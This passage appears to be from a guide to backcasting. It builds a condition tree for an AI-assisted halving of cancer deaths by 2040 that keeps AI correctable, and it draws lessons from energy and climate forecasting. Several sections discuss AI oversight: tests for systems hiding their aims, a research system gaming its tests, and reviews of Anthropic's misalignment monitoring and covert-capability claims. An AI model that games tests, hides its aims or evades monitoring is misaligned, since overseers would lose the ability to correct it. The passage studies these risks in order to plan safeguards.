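Here is an end state with two sentences:

> By 2040, AI has halved the number of people worldwide who die of cancer each year, compared with 2026. People can still correct or shut down the AI systems, and no firm or state has used them to take power.

Since the second sentence already asks for control, the group has to say what makes correction possible and what stops people from seizing power.

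Fewer people die of cancer if fewer get it, if doctors find it earlier or if treatment improves. AI has to contribute to at least one of these, so the group lists AI-assisted discoveries (condition 1) and the patient data researchers would need to make them (2). Finding out which discoveries work in people requires clinical trial capacity (3). Patients, including those who cannot pay, must then get access to treatment (4).

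The group next considers control. People can correct a system only if they can tell that something is wrong with it and the system doesn't block the correction. The group therefore adds evidence of alignment (5), which comes from tests that show whether a system pursues what its users intend even when it is unlikely to be caught doing otherwise. Somebody must also have both the authority and the technical means to stop a system over the objections of those who profit from it (6). Trained staff must be able to take over, or nobody will dare to stop the system (7).

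The last part concerns power. A company might use very capable AI to escape any outside authority, so the group adds enforceable rules on developers (8). A government might use it to escape its own citizens' control, so courts, legislatures and security forces must be able to refuse the government's orders (9). A state might also use AI to dominate other states, so rival states need an agreement that prevents this (10).

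The group now looks for a story in which all ten conditions hold and the end state still fails. It soon finds one, in which inspectors examine every medical AI system thoroughly but a general uses a military one to seize the capital. The group had been thinking of cancer research when it wrote the rules on developers, so it has to extend them to all highly capable AI. Then it can start deleting conditions.

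| Condition | If the group strikes it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted discoveries | AI could still help hospitals deliver known treatments to more people | Has alternatives |
| 2. Patient data | Researchers could recruit volunteers or produce new laboratory data | Has alternatives |
| 3. Clinical trial capacity | Nobody knows which new treatments work | Survives for new treatments |
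| 4. Access to treatment | Too few patients benefit to halve the world total | Survives |
| 5. Evidence of alignment | People may miss a fault or fail to correct it, unless the systems are too limited to resist | Has an alternative, at a price |
| 6. Authority and means to stop a system | Nobody can shut it down | Survives |
| 7. Trained staff who can take over | Patients would die during a shutdown, unless a separate system can replace the first | Has an alternative |
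| 8. Enforceable rules on developers | A company can break any promise that has become expensive, unless the state owns the developers | Has an alternative, at a price |
| 9. Institutions that can refuse a government | A government can use AI to stay in power | Survives |
| 10. Agreement between rival states | One state may dominate, unless several have comparable systems | Has an alternative |

Access to treatment remains a condition because the target is worldwide. If three in ten of the world's cancer deaths occur in rich countries, saving every patient there would cut the total by only 30 per cent. A vision of AI curing cancer that leaves out drug prices and rural clinics would therefore miss its own target. The result would change if the end state covered only one rich country, so the group should have agreed on the worldwide scope before it began.

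Trial capacity remains a condition, though it would matter less if most of the gain came from better use of existing drugs, because researchers could learn a good deal about those by comparing patient records. To test a new molecule, somebody has to give it to people and wait. A future AI might predict the human response so well that regulators accept its prediction instead. But relying on that would replace an ordinary condition with a speculative one, and the group would have to explain how regulators came to trust the prediction, since they would probably want trials first.

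The alignment entry is the most relevant to whether backcasting makes such conditions harder to drop. A sceptic in the group could argue that cancer research needs only tool AI, which has no aims of its own to hide, so the group doesn't need tests for hidden aims. This is a fair use of the deletion test, but it is also an easy way to drop an awkward condition.

The safeguard is to run the test again on the replacement. Someone must check that the tools are only tools. Because the end state covers all highly capable AI, someone must also keep every developer to tools, even though more independent systems might earn far more money. The group has exchanged a research problem for a governance problem, which may be no easier. Both routes still depend on a broader condition, that outsiders can verify that correction will work.

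Public ownership of developers has a similar drawback. It replaces rules on private companies, but it gives the government control of the most capable AI, so the institutions that can refuse a government have to be stronger. Even ordinary regulation carries some of this risk, because an agency that can halt a company's work can do so for a president's private reasons. The group should therefore work on conditions 8 and 9 together.

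After these changes, the tree looks like this. Every entry at the two upper levels is necessary as far as the group knows, and the alternatives are at the lowest level.

- **AI halves cancer deaths worldwide** (all of these)
  - AI contributes enough, through *any of these*: new treatments, earlier detection, prevention, better delivery of existing care
  - Researchers have the data, from *any of these*: patient records, volunteers, new laboratory work
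  - Someone shows what works in patients, through *any of these*: clinical trials, or comparison of records for treatments already in use
  - Patients can get the treatment wherever they live and whatever they earn
- **People can correct or shut down the systems** (all of these)
  - Outsiders can verify that correction will work, through *any of these*: evidence of alignment, or proof that systems are only tools and a rule that keeps them so
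  - Named people have the authority and the means to stop a system
  - Care continues during a shutdown, through *any of these*: trained staff, or a second system that doesn't share the first one's faults
- **No firm or state uses AI to take power** (all of these)
  - Someone outside each developer can compel it, through *any of these*: enforceable rules on companies, or public ownership with independent inspection
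  - Courts, legislatures and security forces can refuse a government
  - No state can overpower the rest, because of *any of these*: a verified agreement, or several states with comparable systems

If the group has thought of useful measures that don't appear in the tree, such as a common international format for medical records, it should keep them on a separate list. The tree also lacks dates and probabilities, which the group adds when it checks whether people could meet the conditions in time.

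The group can also test the end state itself by removing its second sentence. The lower part of the tree then loses its purpose, because AI could halve cancer deaths in a dictatorship or in a world where nobody can switch it off. Evidence of alignment would keep some value, since a research system that games its tests would waste years of trials, but the trials would eventually show which drugs were useless. Working backward from fewer cancer deaths will not by itself lead a group to most of the conditions for governing AI, so somebody has to care enough about governance to include it in the end state.

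### The soft path compared with events

Lovins's 1976 article allows an unusually good test of claims of necessity because its figures for 2000 can now be checked. It sketched a path on which the United States would use about 95 quads of energy that year, up from about 75 in 1976. According to Berkeley Lab, the country actually used just under 100 quads (105 exajoules). In 1972, the Department of the Interior had forecast 201 exajoules, nearly twice the real figure.

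Lovins reviewed the record after forty years in Trellis' *A trip down the soft energy path*. He put the soft-path total 4 per cent below actual energy use, or 0.8 per cent below after adjusting for actual economic growth, while the best econometric forecasts of the time were 60 to 70 per cent too high. He also insisted that the soft-path total was never a forecast.

The actual energy supply differed greatly from the sketch. Penn State's *'Soft' and 'Hard' Energy Paths* reproduces the soft-path graph, in which coal, oil and gas shrink while "soft technologies" such as solar heating, wind and fuels from farm waste take over. These technologies were to supply roughly 30 per cent of the country's energy by 2000, but renewable sources other than large dams supplied about 3 per cent. Fossil fuels and nuclear power supplied nearly all the rest.

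American energy use therefore came close to the soft-path total without the soft-path supply. Anyone who had listed "rapid growth of solar and wind" as essential for keeping demand near 95 quads would have been wrong. People still disagree about what kept demand down. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog hostile to Lovins, accepts that the total was only 4 per cent short but attributes this to a lost decade of demand growth, after which energy use began to climb again at close to 2 per cent a year. Lovins and Lotspeich (1999), in *Energy Surprises for the 21st Century*, credit efficiency, and note that energy use per dollar of output had fallen in all but five of the years since 1976.

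A slump alone would not produce such a steady fall in energy per dollar. High oil prices might, and so would the fuel standards for cars that Congress passed in 1975. The condition "demand stays low" could probably be met in several ways, and the country used more than one. Demand came out about right, even though energy per dollar did not fall by close to half until 2008, and Lovins had hoped for that by about the turn of the century.

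The soft supply technologies mattered because the goal was a renewable economy by about 2025, which by definition requires renewable technologies, and not a particular total of energy use. Lovins wrote in 1976 that the distinction between the paths rested on the technical and political structure of the energy system, not on how much energy people used. The target date has passed, and the country still gets most of its energy from fossil fuels. Low demand was one of the conditions for the soft path, but it was clearly not sufficient, since it came close to being met and the end state did not follow.

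Low demand may not have been strictly necessary either. Lovins's graph showed energy use falling after 2000, but he added that an entirely soft supply was practicable in the long run "with or without" that fall. He considered the later savings helpful, but a reader who saw only the graph would have thought they were required.

Natural gas, as a bridge between fossil fuels and renewables, is an example of an alternative that nobody had found yet. Lovins chose mainly coal as the bridge because experts believed that natural gas was scarce and came mostly as a by-product of oil. In Trellis he calls this the article's main error and says that he would now choose gas. A deletion test in 1976 would have kept coal on the tree for good reasons, but the experts who ran it would have been wrong about geology.

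Lovins also claimed that the hard and soft paths were mutually exclusive, because money, skills and political support committed to one would be unavailable for the other. He maintains that events have confirmed this, but the record supports a weaker claim. Big coal and nuclear plants did compete with renewables and probably delayed them, but the same country built those plants, used far less energy than forecasters expected, and by 2015 was getting 68 per cent of its new generating capacity from renewable sources. Groups that work on AI should be careful with similar claims. Someone who argues that open competition between AI companies rules out serious safety work may have shown only that competition makes such work slower and more expensive.

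Lovins also made the growth of soft technologies conditional on "aggressive support". By his count, federal policy was largely hostile to them for 32 of the next 40 years, and they took off about 35 years late. This explanation is somewhat better than the familiar excuse that some condition went unmet, because he named the condition in advance and it was partly tried. A 1978 law gave independent power producers a fair chance to compete, and renewables grew in the early and middle 1980s until opponents weakened the law. That is decent evidence that support helped, but it doesn't show that support on the scale Lovins wanted would have produced 30 per cent by 2000.

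### Why a backcast still needs forecasts

Despite the poor record of the official energy forecasts, the Swedish researchers Mattias Höjer and Lars-Göran Mattsson argued in 2000 that forecasting and backcasting complement each other. In their view, planners should first compare the future they want with the best available forecasts, and turn to backcasting if the trends lead somewhere else. Once planners have a path to that future, they need forecasts and models again to estimate the effect of each measure.

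Kishita and colleagues, including Höjer, sharply distinguish backcasts from predictive scenarios, because prediction requires a fairly stable system and backcasting is for changing the system. But they accept that a backcast can contain predictions. In one of their examples, a recent Swedish study, Höjer and others set a goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions from Swedes' travel and freight by 63 per cent between 2018 and 2035. They described a future that met the goal and compared it with one that followed the trends.

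Höjer and Mattsson are right, and the cancer example shows how much can depend on a forecast. Suppose that a growing and ageing population would raise the number of cancer deaths by 40 per cent by 2040 if nothing else changed. For every 100 deaths in 2026, there would be 140 in 2040, and the end state allows only 50. Prevention and treatment would have to avert 90 of the 140 deaths, or 64 per cent, but a group that ignored the forecast would plan to avert only 50 per cent. The extra effort might require more trials, more clinics and perhaps a different mix of discoveries. Population is also suitable for forecasting because the people in the exercise have little influence over how many people turn seventy.

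AI forecasts are harder to treat as outside variables because they depend on people's decisions. Whether AI surpasses human researchers by 2030, for example, depends on how much developers spend and whether governments let them continue. If the group treats that date as fixed, it will look only for safeguards that people can build in four years. It will not consider slowing development, even though the rules on its own tree might give someone the power to do that. American energy officials made the same mistake when they took growing demand as given and looked for places to put the reactors. The group can use the forecast safely if it notes beside the date which decisions the forecaster took for granted, and checks whether any of the people who make those decisions are in the room.

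## Checking whether the conditions can be met in time

The cancer group now has a tree of conditions, but it doesn't know whether people could meet them by 2040. DPMC tells New Zealand's officials to put a backcast's steps and decisions on a timeline, and warns that people can be too optimistic even when they work backward. To help correct for this, the group can use simple arithmetic to work out when somebody would have to start on each condition, how much of it is already in place, and the odds of meeting all the conditions.

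### Lead times

A condition's lead time is how long people need to bring it about. To find the latest date they can start, the group subtracts the lead time from the date by which the condition must hold. If one condition has to be in place before work on the next can begin, the group adds the two lead times. If people can work on both at once, the group uses only the longer one.

Suppose a new cancer drug needs eight years from its first trial in patients to its approval, and four more to reach most of the people who could benefit, many of whom live in countries with few cancer clinics. To reach them by 2040, the drug must enter patient trials by 2028 and gain approval by 2036. The group is meeting in December 2026, so AI has a year or two to discover the drug. A drug that AI discovers in 2033 may eventually save millions of lives, but it will hardly help to halve deaths by 2040.

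This result means that unless trials become much shorter, most of the halving has to come from prevention, earlier detection and better delivery of existing treatments. A group that started from the present and asked what AI might discover would probably have focused on new drugs.

Trials can become shorter. Regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, because companies ran stages of the work side by side and governments paid for factories before the results were in. That speed also depended on infections being common enough for the trials to produce an answer within months. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign instead, such as a shrinking tumour. The group should therefore estimate the work and the waiting in each lead time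 separately, since money and AI can speed up the work but mostly not the waiting.

The conditions on control also have lead times. Suppose a parliament needs three years to pass a law on AI inspection, the new inspection body needs two years to hire and equip its staff, and the first full round of inspections takes a year. These steps follow one another, so the lead time is six years. An agreement between rival states, with a way to check that each side keeps to it, might take eight. Diplomats can negotiate while the parliament debates, so both conditions could be met in eight years rather than fourteen.

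Groups tend to guess how long such things should take, which makes the plan too optimistic again. It is better to look up how long similar things took. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due to apply later. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and took effect in April 1997. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and has still not taken effect, because several of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Eight years for an AI treaty is therefore optimistic, and the group should note that the treaty may never take effect.

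### When the AI conditions fall due

For control, the group has to count back from the arrival of highly capable AI instead of from 2040. Current forecasts of when it will arrive differ by more than ten years.

The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect a longer wait. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated that full automation was as likely to come after 2040 as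 before it.

These forecasts are about somewhat different achievements, so the group can't average them. It can still see what each would mean for its plan.

| Forecast | Year of arrival | Latest start on inspection (six years) | Latest start on a treaty (eight years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, later end of the range | 2029 | 2023 | 2021 |
| Patel | 2030 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Erdil, median | 2040 | 2034 | 2032 |

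If Hassabis or Patel is right, ordinary lawmaking and diplomacy are already too late. If the group waits until the 2030s, the latest start that Erdil's median allows, it has an even chance of being too late. Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion, a burst of AI improving AI, before 2029, and expected it to produce AI better than any human expert. Inspection would have had to start in 2023 to be ready in that case. So someone who wants no more than a one-in-five chance of being caught unprepared should start at once, even if they find Erdil the most convincing of the three.

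The speed of development also affects how much a law has to cover by the time it passes. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, as much AI development happens in the three years a parliament spends on a bill as used to happen in six. A bill that names particular tests will probably be out of date when it passes, so the backcasting group might rewrite the condition as a law that lets inspectors choose their own tests.

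### How much of the alignment condition exists today

The time needed to meet a condition depends partly on how much of it has already been met. If progress can be measured, the group can calculate how fast it needs to be. Suppose that 40 per cent of the world's cancer patients now get adequate treatment and the path requires 80 per cent by 2038. The share must then rise by 40 percentage points in twelve years, or about 3.3 points a year. If it has recently risen by one point a year, it must rise more than three times as fast.

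Nobody has a scale like this for alignment. The nearest thing is a developer's own argument that its systems are safe, together with an outsider's opinion of that argument. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long argument of this kind, its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers risks from its models between February and July. The misalignment chapter rests on several claims that must all hold. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (they probably couldn't do much harm unnoticed), that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from lesser kinds. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, points out that the rating was "very low" six months earlier.

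METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this chapter in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

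The reviewers rated the risk low mainly because AI capabilities were limited. The cancer group's end state includes highly capable AI, so that reason will no longer hold by 2040, and safety will depend on the safeguards and the alignment training. So the group should not enter "low risk in 2026" on its tree as partial progress toward alignment in 2040.

The reviewers didn't find the models to be misaligned, but the condition on the tree is that outsiders can verify that correction will work. If competent outsiders read a developer's full internal argument and still can't rule out misalignment, that condition isn't met, even if the models are aligned.

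METR's other reviews in 2026 fit this pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the company's evidence was inadequate to show it. Part of that evidence was a staff survey that was too small and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not yet do such research. That kind of judgement needs to be rechecked often, because newer models may be able to. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still considered the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

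Outside inspection has made more progress than alignment. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The November review drew on extensive non-public data. A future inspection body could use this experience, which might shorten the two years the group allowed for hiring and equipping one. But Anthropic chooses whether to give this access, so the arrangement doesn't yet meet the condition that someone outside each developer can compel access.

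It is harder to estimate how long the research itself will take. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. If that is right, any lead time for "evidence of alignment" is a guess, and the group should write "unknown" beside the condition and assume that the latest starting date is now.

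### The odds of meeting all the conditions

Each condition may look achievable on its own even when meeting all of them is unlikely. Four of the conditions in the cancer tree are that researchers can show which treatments work, patients everywhere can get them, outsiders can verify that correction will work, and someone outside each developer can compel it. If the group gives each a probability of 0.8, assuming that the ones before it have been met, the joint probability (the chance that all four hold) is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, so the plan would probably fail.

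Now suppose a newspaper describes the cancer future but mentions only the treatments and the patients. Readers who multiply the probabilities of those two conditions get 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so the future appears to have a nearly two in three chance instead of being less likely than not. Leaving out a condition has the same effect on the calculation as treating it as certain.

The words "assuming that people have met the ones before it" are essential. For any four conditions A, B, C and D, the rule is:

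P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × P(D, given A, B and C).

Meeting one condition often makes another more likely. A parliament may be reluctant to give inspectors strong powers until reliable tests for AI systems exist. Suppose a plan has four conditions. Enforceable powers have a 0.6 chance overall but 0.8 if the tests exist, and the other three conditions have a 0.8 chance each. A group that multiplies by 0.6 underestimates the joint probability as 0.31 instead of 0.41. If the group instead knows only that each condition has a 0.8 chance taken alone, not how they are connected, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0.2, if no two ever fail together, to 0.8, if they always fail together.

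A condition is more likely to be met when the tree forks, giving more than one way to meet it. For example, outsiders can verify correction either through evidence of alignment or through proof that the systems are only tools, with a rule that keeps them so. If the first way has a 0.5 chance of working and the second has a 0.4 chance when the first fails, the chance that at least one works is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.7. A group that overlooks its alternatives will underestimate its chances.

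The full tree has ten entries at its second level, and if each has a probability of 0.8, the joint probability falls to 0.11. This estimate may be too low, because people rarely give any single item a probability close to 1, and they easily forget that a world that has met nine hard conditions is probably competent enough to meet the tenth. At 0.95 each, the joint probability is 0.60. But the tree may be missing a necessary condition, which would make even a careful estimate too high.

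Because the total is so sensitive, it is more useful for comparing plans than for stating the odds of a good future. Raising one condition's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total by a fifth, while raising another's from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only a ninth, so effort usually helps most when spent on the least likely condition. It also helps to estimate each probability twice, once assuming that people carry out the plan and once assuming that they don't. If a treaty has a 0.3 chance either way, nothing in the plan makes it more likely.

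People misjudge joint probabilities even when they can see every condition. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an imaginary woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had campaigned against discrimination and nuclear power. When they asked people to rank statements about her by probability, the great majority put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy and argued that people make it because they judge probability by how well a description fits, and a feminist bank teller sounds more like Linda.

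They found the same error in experts' predictions about politics. In one experiment, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its prediction required an additional event. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies this to futurists, whose extra details can make a prediction seem more plausible while making it less probable.

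A backcast is full of specific details, which pose a serious danger. If the group writes that a Ghanaian clinic gets its first AI scanner in 2031 and that a nurse there catches a tumour the local doctor had missed, readers will find the whole future easier to believe, even though the added details make it less likely, because more has to happen for it to come true.

Adding a necessary condition is different. If the end state always depended on someone being able to compel AI developers, writing that down corrects an overestimate of its chances but doesn't reduce them. A group that lists ten conditions may therefore look more pessimistic than one that lists three, even though both are describing the same future.

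One remedy is to ask about numbers of cases instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman noticed that the fallacy becomes much less common when people think about how many out of a hundred fit each description. Later psychologists suggested that some of the error comes from the word "probable", which people may take to mean "plausible". A group can ask, "If a hundred countries tried this plan, how many would get the inspection law? Of those, how many would get inspectors who can stop a product?" Asked this way, people can see why the second number can't be larger than the first.

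### When there is not enough time

If a group finds in 2026 that its end state can't be reached in time, the finding is useful because people can still change their plans and the group knows which condition is responsible. Lovins's opponents in the energy industry could have run the same check on their own programme by asking how many reactors American firms could build each year. Others can also dispute a negative answer. If a trial expert says that eight years should be five, the group can use the new figure and see whether the answer changes.

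The group can then change the date. Moving the cancer end state from 2040 to 2047 would let new drugs enter trials as late as 2035. It can instead change the end state, perhaps to cutting deaths by a quarter, which existing treatments might achieve if more people received them. Or it can increase the effort. If governments paid for enough trial sites to shorten the eight years to four, drugs could start trials in 2032 and still reach patients by 2040. The group can state the downside of each option, such as the lives lost during the extra seven years or the money spent.

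Setting a later date for the end state gives the group no extra time to establish control of AI. The group can instead restrict the end state to tool AI, if it can keep developers from building anything else. It can ask for more effort, such as emergency legislation or far more alignment researchers. Or it can try to push back the arrival date by slowing AI development, which a number of researchers and industry leaders now favour.

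Whichever it chooses, the group should keep the old version beside the new one and record the reason for the change. It should not shorten a lead time or raise a probability just because the answer was unwelcome, or quietly relax a condition so that the date, the end state and the effort can stay the same.

### How climate pathways kept their targets

Climate policy shows how that can happen over decades, even when the people involved are capable and mostly honest. Many pathways for limiting global warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees are backcasts of a kind. The modeller fixes the temperature limit, which determines a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide people can still emit. A computer model then searches for the cheapest combination of measures that stays within that budget.

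The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated in *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* (2018) that the world could emit about 580 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 degrees. At the 2018 rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, that budget would last roughly fourteen years.

The condition that emissions fall fast enough to stay within the budget has an obvious alternative. If people can later take carbon dioxide back out of the air, what has to fit is the difference:

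emissions − removals ≤ budget.

If the world emits 1,000 billion tonnes before emissions stop, it will exceed the budget by 420 billion. A modeller can still make the model meet the target, either by requiring governments to cut emissions by that amount or by assuming that somebody removes the excess after 2050.

Models that minimize cost commonly discount future costs at about 5 per cent a year, which favors the second option. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2080 for 200 dollars counts as about 11 dollars in 2020, so a model will select it over a cut that costs 50 dollars in 2020. The removal would come partly from new forests and partly from bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, in which power stations burn plants and bury the carbon dioxide the plants took from the air.

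According to the IPCC, all the pathways that kept warming to 1.5 degrees with little or no overshoot removed between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. The upper figure is nearly 24 years of emissions at the 2018 rate. Three years earlier, the climate scientist Kevin Anderson had reported in *Nature Geoscience* that, of 400 pathways with at least an even chance of keeping warming to 2 degrees, 344 assumed large-scale removal. In the other 56, global emissions peaked around 2010, which was already in the past. A lead-time check would have shown that the original condition had failed and that the target now depended on large-scale removal.

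Meanwhile, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024. The second edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Smith et al., 2024) put total removal at about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it from forests and other conventional land management. Newer methods, including bioenergy with carbon capture, machines that filter the air and charcoal buried in soil, removed about 1.3 million tonnes, less than a tenth of one per cent of the total. To remove even one billion tonnes a year by 2050, these methods would have to grow by nearly 30 per cent every year. Solar power has grown that fast, so it isn't impossible, but people want to buy the electricity that solar panels produce, while removal mostly needs a government to pay for it.

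### The dispute over carbon removal

In *The trouble with negative emissions*, Anderson and Peters (2016) found it disturbing that removal was pivotal in the pathways but almost absent from discussions of climate policy. Ministers heard that 2 degrees was still achievable, but seldom that this now depended on removal. Magill (2016) reported that Anderson and Peters called removal technology "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" and denied that it was an insurance policy. Insurance is for when the main plan fails, but the pathways had made removal part of that plan. If removal fails, the people who suffer will mostly be younger or poorer than those who decided to rely on it.

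Kartha and Dooley (2016), in *The risks of relying on tomorrow's 'negative emissions'*, described three ways that removing carbon dioxide from the air could fail. The technology might never work on the necessary scale. It might work but take so much land from farming and wildlife that people refuse to allow it. Or it might work for a time and then be undone, as when a planted forest burns.

Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson cover a longer period in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020). Climate targets changed from stabilizing emissions to percentage cuts, then to concentrations of greenhouse gases in the air, carbon budgets and finally temperatures. New technological promises accompanied each change, from efficiency and nuclear power to carbon capture and later carbon removal. McLaren and Markusson argue that each promise made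 immediate action look less urgent, so governments could put it off again. Their history shows that the promises and delays occurred together, but it is harder to show that the promises caused the delays, since governments that didn't want to offend motorists and coal miners would probably have found another reason to delay.

Supporters of carbon removal answered Anderson and Peters in a letter to *Science*. According to Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016), they compared developing removal to throwing a life preserver to someone who is drowning. It may not save the person, but withholding it would be worse. This is a good argument for developing removal, which Anderson and Peters also supported. But it doesn't justify cutting emissions more slowly on the assumption that removal will work, which is what they objected to.

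The modellers have a better reply, which is that their pathways show what a target would require without predicting that anyone will do it. Some carbon removal is hard to avoid, because farming and aviation will probably keep producing some emissions. Minx and colleagues (2018), reviewing the research, called removal technologies an almost indispensable part of meeting the Paris Agreement's goals, particularly the 1.5-degree one. On this view, the models served their purpose by showing how little time was left to meet the targets.

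Modellers also showed that they could restore the original condition. Grubler and colleagues (2018), in *A low energy demand scenario for meeting the 1.5 °C target*, built a pathway that needs no bioenergy with carbon capture and relies on forests and other land for the remaining carbon removal. In it, the world's final energy use falls by about 40 per cent by 2050 even as living standards rise. That condition is very demanding, as Lovins's soft path was, but readers can see this and begin to argue about it now.

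The reply is a better defence of the models than of how people used them. A pathway that shows a target requires 500 billion tonnes of removal is a useful backcast. But ministers left out that condition and repeated only that the target was within reach, and the modellers knew this for years. The modellers could have published the amount of removal, its lead time and the present rate next to every claim that a target was still achievable.

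### Substituted conditions in AI

The climate case is more worrying than one in which a condition disappears, because modellers kept checking every pathway against the carbon budget while the assumed way of keeping to it changed. Cuts that governments already knew how to make gave way to carbon removal that nobody had achieved on the scale required. The cuts are a substituted condition, one that planners replace with an easier or more speculative condition so that they can keep the end state. Substitution isn't always wrong. For example, natural gas would have been a better bridge than coal on Lovins's soft path. But planners need to estimate the replacement's lead time and probability separately, and assess present progress towards it.

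The closest parallel in AI is the plan to have AI solve alignment. In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a team that would build an AI system able to do alignment research roughly as well as people. The team would then use it to work out, within four years, how to control much more capable systems. OpenAI disbanded the team the following May. Others still pursue the idea, and it has become more plausible as AI does a growing share of research. But it changes an entry on the tree from "researchers can show that the system does what its users intend" to "an AI system can show this, and people have good reason to believe it". The new version looks faster, but it depends on trusting an AI system before anyone has finished working out how to tell whether that trust is justified.

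A condition can also become weaker while keeping its name. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the third version abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility, according to the summary of their exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei may be right that a company can't sensibly stop alone while its rivals continue, but a backcast from 2024 that listed "developers have scaling policies that make them stop" as a condition would need revising. Someone who checked only whether Anthropic still had a scaling policy would have marked the condition as met.

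## Running the exercise with a group, and what lasts afterwards

Planners usually work backward in groups, although one well-read adviser could draw up the cancer tree alone in a week. They do this because no single person knows enough about drug trials, AI inspection and treaties, and because the people in the room may later have to meet the conditions. The organiser's choices affect what the group notices and what anyone does about it afterwards.

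### Whom to invite

TU Delft's slides define stakeholders as the people and organisations that can influence a development or be influenced by it. For cancer and AI that is nearly everyone, so the organiser needs a narrower rule. A practical one is to sketch a condition tree beforehand and, for each condition, invite someone who would have to bring it about and someone who could block it. For the cancer group, this gives a drug regulator, a hospital manager from a poor country, an AI developer, a member of parliament and a diplomat. The organiser should add a patient and at least one person who thinks the end state is impossible and will say so.

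Uneven technical knowledge is a particular problem in exercises about AI. If the only participant who understands the systems works for the company that sells them, the others will tend to accept that person's account of how safe the systems are. If there are two specialists with different employers, the group will at least hear them disagree.

### Writing the end state or receiving it

DPMC warns that backcasting does not support divergent or creative thinking, and advises officials to imagine the future in a separate exercise. The workshop can then concentrate on working backward. But people who are given a finished future may not feel responsible for it.

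Kishita and colleagues ask organisers to decide both which parts of the process participants join (defining the problem, setting the goal, writing the scenario, analysing it) and how much influence they have there. If citizens spend a day commenting on a goal that experts have already set, the project is only weakly participatory.

A reasonable compromise is to send out a draft end state a week ahead and let the group amend it in the first hour. If the group wants to remove the sentence about correcting or shutting down the AI, it should do so by an open vote, since most of the governance conditions follow from that sentence.

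### Time and questions

Kishita and colleagues describe a Dutch project on household food that held one workshop to imagine futures and another to work backward from them. Between the workshops, researchers turned the ideas into scenarios and assessed them. A gap like this gives the organiser time to check what participants said at the first meeting, such as a claim that a cancer trial takes four years. With even more time, a group can test its path against several exploratory scenarios. Kok and colleagues analysed a series of workshops on Europe's fresh water that combined such scenarios with backcasting.

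Many groups have only a day, and they may spend most of it describing the future, because people usually enjoy imagining a world without cancer more than arguing about inspectors' salaries. A group with six hours might spend one describing the end state, three working backward from it, one looking for flaws in the plan, and the last deciding who does what.

Kishita and colleagues note that most of what experienced facilitators know about running these workshops is still unwritten. The most useful habit is probably to speak of the path in the past tense and to refuse answers that name nobody. Suppose a participant says that researchers had solved alignment by 2032. The facilitator can ask:

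- How did an outsider find out that they had?
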